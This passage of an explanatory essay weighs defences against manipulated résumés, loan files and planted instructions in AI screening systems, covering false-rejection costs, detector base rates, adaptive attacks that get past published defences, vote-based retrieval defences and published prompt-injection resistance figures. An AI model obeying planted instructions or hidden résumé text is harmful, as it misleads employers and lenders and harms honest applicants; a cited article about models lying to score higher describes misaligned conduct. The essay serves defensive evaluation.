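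The increases in false rejections, 12.5% for the prompt and 10.4% for training, are also percentage points. Using both defences together raised false rejections by 19.4 points, a figure the abstract does not give, so the system rejected 42% of the honest candidates it had accepted without defences.

Part of the protection may come from the model being stricter, since a system that rejected everyone would have an attack success rate of zero. A tester could check this by making the undefended model equally strict, so that it also accepted only 26.8% of honest candidates, and then attacking it.

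"False" here means that the model accepted a candidate before the defence was added and rejected her afterwards, not that a recruiter considered her suitable. The three human raters agreed on whether a candidate was a match in only 41% of 61 cases. Models disagreed even more, with a small DeepSeek model accepting 80.3% of candidates and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepting 19.9%. An employer's choice of model can therefore matter more to honest candidates than its choice of defence. The paper does not name the model used in the defence tests, but the 46.2% acceptance rate matches that of Qwen3 8B, a small model, with its reasoning switched off.

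### Who pays for false rejections

If 10 of 1,000 job applicants manipulate their résumés, then on these figures using both defences would stop two or three successful manipulations, but about 192 honest candidates who would otherwise have been accepted would be rejected. If the employer considers one false rejection as bad as one successful manipulation, the defences are worthwhile only if more than 42% of applicants manipulate their résumés.

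In hiring, false rejections mostly harm the rejected candidates, who seldom learn why they failed. The employer still fills the job. If a manipulated résumé gets through screening, the employer may lose only an hour to an interview, in which the missing experience is likely to show. An employer is therefore unlikely to notice false rejections unless it counts them, as Mu and colleagues recommend.

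A bank also loses income when a defence turns away good borrowers. In the earlier example of 10,000 applications, 40 of the 100 manipulated ones each won a £20,000 loan that was never repaid. A defence that cut successful attacks by 62% would save about £500,000. If it also turned away an extra 19.4% of the 9,900 honest applicants, and each was worth £825 to the bank, like the low-risk bakery, the bank would lose nearly £1.6 million. It would miss this loss if it counted only the attacks it stopped. However, lending systems may behave quite differently from résumé screeners.

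Input cleaning probably does less harm, because the system can remove the hidden text and judge the candidate on the rest. Mu and colleagues recommend cleaning but did not test it. They also advise employers to keep the original file for auditors. A crude cleaner would delete the invisible text that scanned documents often contain to make them readable to software. Cleaning also doesn't address visible text, such as the one sentence of praise that moved candidates up the list in Baxi and colleagues' experiment.

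### Why most alarms are false

Like suspicious loan officers, detectors raise mostly false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 files are manipulated, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of honest files. It raises 0.90 × 100 = 90 correct alarms and 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 false ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or 15%, are real. In general, if p is the manipulated share, c the share of manipulated files the detector catches and f the share of honest files it flags:

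share of alarms that are real = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

| Manipulated files | Caught | Honest files flagged | Alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 585 | 15% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 595 | 17% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.5% | 140 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 509 | 2% |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth would make most alarms real, whereas catching every manipulated file would barely raise the share that are real. A vendor that advertises only its catch rate omits the more important figure, its false alarm rate.

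Reviewing 585 files for 15 minutes each takes about 146 hours, or £4,400 at £30 an hour. If 40% of the 90 manipulated files would otherwise have changed a decision, the reviews could prevent 36 wrong decisions at about £122 each. That is cheap for a £20,000 loan but far too expensive for a £49 refund. The estimate assumes that reviewers recognise every manipulated file, although five in six of the files they open will not have been manipulated.

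If nobody reviews the alarms, the outcome depends on what the software does with a flagged file. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of PromptGuard, a detector that discards flagged documents along with the information in them. Under one attack, an AI agent protected by it finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks. A rival could exploit this to block an honest supplier's invoices by making them look suspicious.

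### When attackers know the defence

Testers often use a fixed list of attacks, whereas an adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces or improves by trial and error against it. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two evaluations that used adaptive attacks. In one, attackers got past all eight published defences against prompt injection more than half the time. In the other, attempts to make models break their safety rules succeeded over 90% of the time against twelve defences. Such attackers may know more about a model's inner workings than a loan applicant could.

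*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that some defences with low failure rates against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. Some of that gap may be due to harder cases, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive ones covered only 40 that were chosen for their vulnerability.

Training a model on more attacks does not necessarily improve its defence. According to Help Net Security, researchers used two automated tools to attack a small model, Qwen3-4B, then trained it on the attacks that worked. Training on the 7,132 successful attacks from one tool gave a weaker defence than training on the 4,282 from the other. At worst, new attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 difficult tasks after the larger training set and in 11 of 40 after the smaller one. That gap could be chance, but the same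 pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks.

PIPETTE rewards the attack tool for finding new kinds of attack, and trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their attacks over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 4 of the 40 difficult tasks. The training did not make the agent less useful. It completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% before.

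Checks outside the model can hold up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups in which a model had to keep a secret. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A simple program that checked each answer before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Its task was easy because it could search the answer for the secret. A program has no such way to check whether the bakery deserves a loan, but it can enforce a rule such as "no automatic payment above £5,000", which a planted instruction cannot override.

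Defenders reply that no single defence has to be perfect. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest to attack an email assistant, detectors blocked many attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, although the contestants kept adapting. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues for combining defences that work in different ways, so that an attacker has to get past all of them at once.

Three independent defences that each let through 10% of attacks together let through only 0.1%, but if all three share the same weakness, 10% may still get through. Adding defences also stops more honest cases. Three independent checks that each stop 5% of honest cases would together stop about 14%.

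### Several documents instead of one

The defences described so far look for something suspicious in a document. A false page about lending policy may contain nothing suspicious, but other documents can outweigh it. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) proposed RobustRAG, which splits the documents found for a question into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers.

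Suppose a system finds ten genuine passages and puts each in its own group. Eight groups vote for the right answer and two for a wrong one. Replacing a genuine passage with a false one can move only one vote from the right answer to the wrong one. Two false passages can change the vote from 8–2 to 6–4, so the right answer still wins, but three can produce a tie. This limit holds however persuasive the false passages are, which is why researchers can prove a guarantee.

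This defence requires ten model calls instead of one, and each call includes only part of the evidence. If one passage states a lending rule and another states an exception for seasonal businesses, the two may never appear in the same call.

The protection also depends on how much of the material is false. *PRA-RAG* (2026) describes a newer way of combining texts, and its standard test poisons 20% of the retrieved texts. The system retrieves eight texts, so 20%, rounded down, is one false text. It then samples groups of three. With one false text, 37.5% of all possible groups would contain it. With two, 64% would contain at least one, so the second would make the task much harder.

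A bank also needs sources that are independent of each other. Three documents uploaded by the bakery's owner count as one source, and so do three news sites that copied the same false report. For its own lending policy, the bank is better off using one approved page that few people can edit than going with whatever most of the old copies say.

### The newest resistance figures

The best models have become much harder to hijack with planted instructions. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from July 2026, in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. If Sol's 15 attempts had been independent, its 15-attempt figure would have been about 38%, so some cases must be much easier to attack than others.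 Against an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

The security firm Gray Swan, which ran these tests, now publishes results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps the test items private so developers cannot train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the success rate within 15 attacks was 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for another open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. A firm that runs an open model on its own servers may therefore need extra defences that a customer of Google or Anthropic does not. These figures may not be comparable with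 the July ones, because Gray Swan has since introduced a second version of the test.

Developers also publish their own results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of injections in outside content, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browser agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without added safeguards and 0.5% with them. No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%.

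Other tests give much worse results. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tested eight leading models on 147 office-work scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. Cohen and Segal work for Alice, which sells AI security and so benefits from alarming results. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public competition with more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, in which every model was successfully attacked at least once. The UK and US governments' AI institutes helped design the competition.

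Resistance to planted instructions is also a poor guide to resistance to false facts, which fooled GPT-5.2 about half the time in the tests by Choi and colleagues. A bank should not treat a 2% success rate for planted instructions as a 2% risk from forged bank statements.

### Limiting the harm

The defences above lower the success rate of attacks. A firm can also use spending caps, delays and reversible actions to lower the average loss from attacks that do succeed. These measures work the same way whether the cause is a forgery, a planted instruction or an honest mistake.

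**Spending caps.** The bank in the earlier example loses 40 × £20,000 = £800,000. If software could approve only loans of up to £5,000, the same 40 attackers would get at most £200,000 without review by a loan officer. Officers would have to review the larger loans, and would miss some forgeries. Reviewing 3,000 of those loans at half an hour each would cost £45,000. Attackers may apply for several small loans, so the bank also needs a cap on the total for each customer and each day.

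**Delays.** Holding a payment for two days gives the bank time to obtain a tax record, but an honest baker with a broken oven loses two days of sales while waiting. A trading firm that waits for a second source before acting on a headline avoids trading on some false news but gets a worse price when the news is true.

**Reversible actions.** The bank could pay the oven manufacturer instead of the applicant, so a fraudster would get an oven rather than cash. A shop could issue store credit first and convert it to money after a week. In recruitment, employers can easily undo an invitation to interview a doubtful candidate but usually can't undo the rejection of a good one, which is a reason to screen leniently and check claims later.

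**Appeals** help people a system has wrongly refused. Suppose the bank refused all 495 honest applicants whose files the detector flagged. If 20% appealed and 90% of those won, the bank would correct 89 mistakes and leave 406. Many applicants would not appeal, either because they did not know why the bank had refused them or because they had already borrowed elsewhere. Fraudsters can appeal too, so the reviewer should ask for evidence that applicants could not have written themselves. The bank can also use appeals to find out which defence causes most of the false refusals.

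These measures suit decisions where the main danger is a large payment. They do little for a job candidate who is turned down without an interview, and none of them makes a decision right. A bank has good reason to use both kinds of defence for large loans, while a cap and a random check may be enough for small refunds.

### Testing a defence in use

A defence is easier to test than a human reviewer because software can decide the same case twice. A bank could run every application through the system with and without the defence, record both results, and act on only one. If 300 of 10,000 decisions differ, staff can check those 300 against tax records or other independent sources to find out how many manipulated applications the defence stopped and how many honest applicants it harmed.

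This comparison misses forgeries that fool both versions, so the bank also needs testers who know the defence, can see the system's answers and may keep trying. The bank should block payment on all their applications. It should also fix the number of attempts beforehand and report the testers' success rate after one, 15 and 100 attempts, because a defence that stops casual cheats may still fail against a patient fraudster. Comparing separate groups of about 80 planted applications each would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 40% to 20%.

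Honest applications are plentiful, so the bank can measure more precisely how often a defence wrongly flags them. With about 1,800 applications verified as honest, it could estimate a false-alarm rate of 5% to within one percentage point. It should break this rate down by type of applicant, because a defence that rarely flags salaried employees might often flag people with foreign documents or seasonal income.

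The bank should then add up the losses prevented, the profit lost on honest customers and the staff time. It should repeat the test whenever the model or the defence changes. A vendor's result on a public benchmark can help the bank decide which defences to try, but cannot replace these figures.
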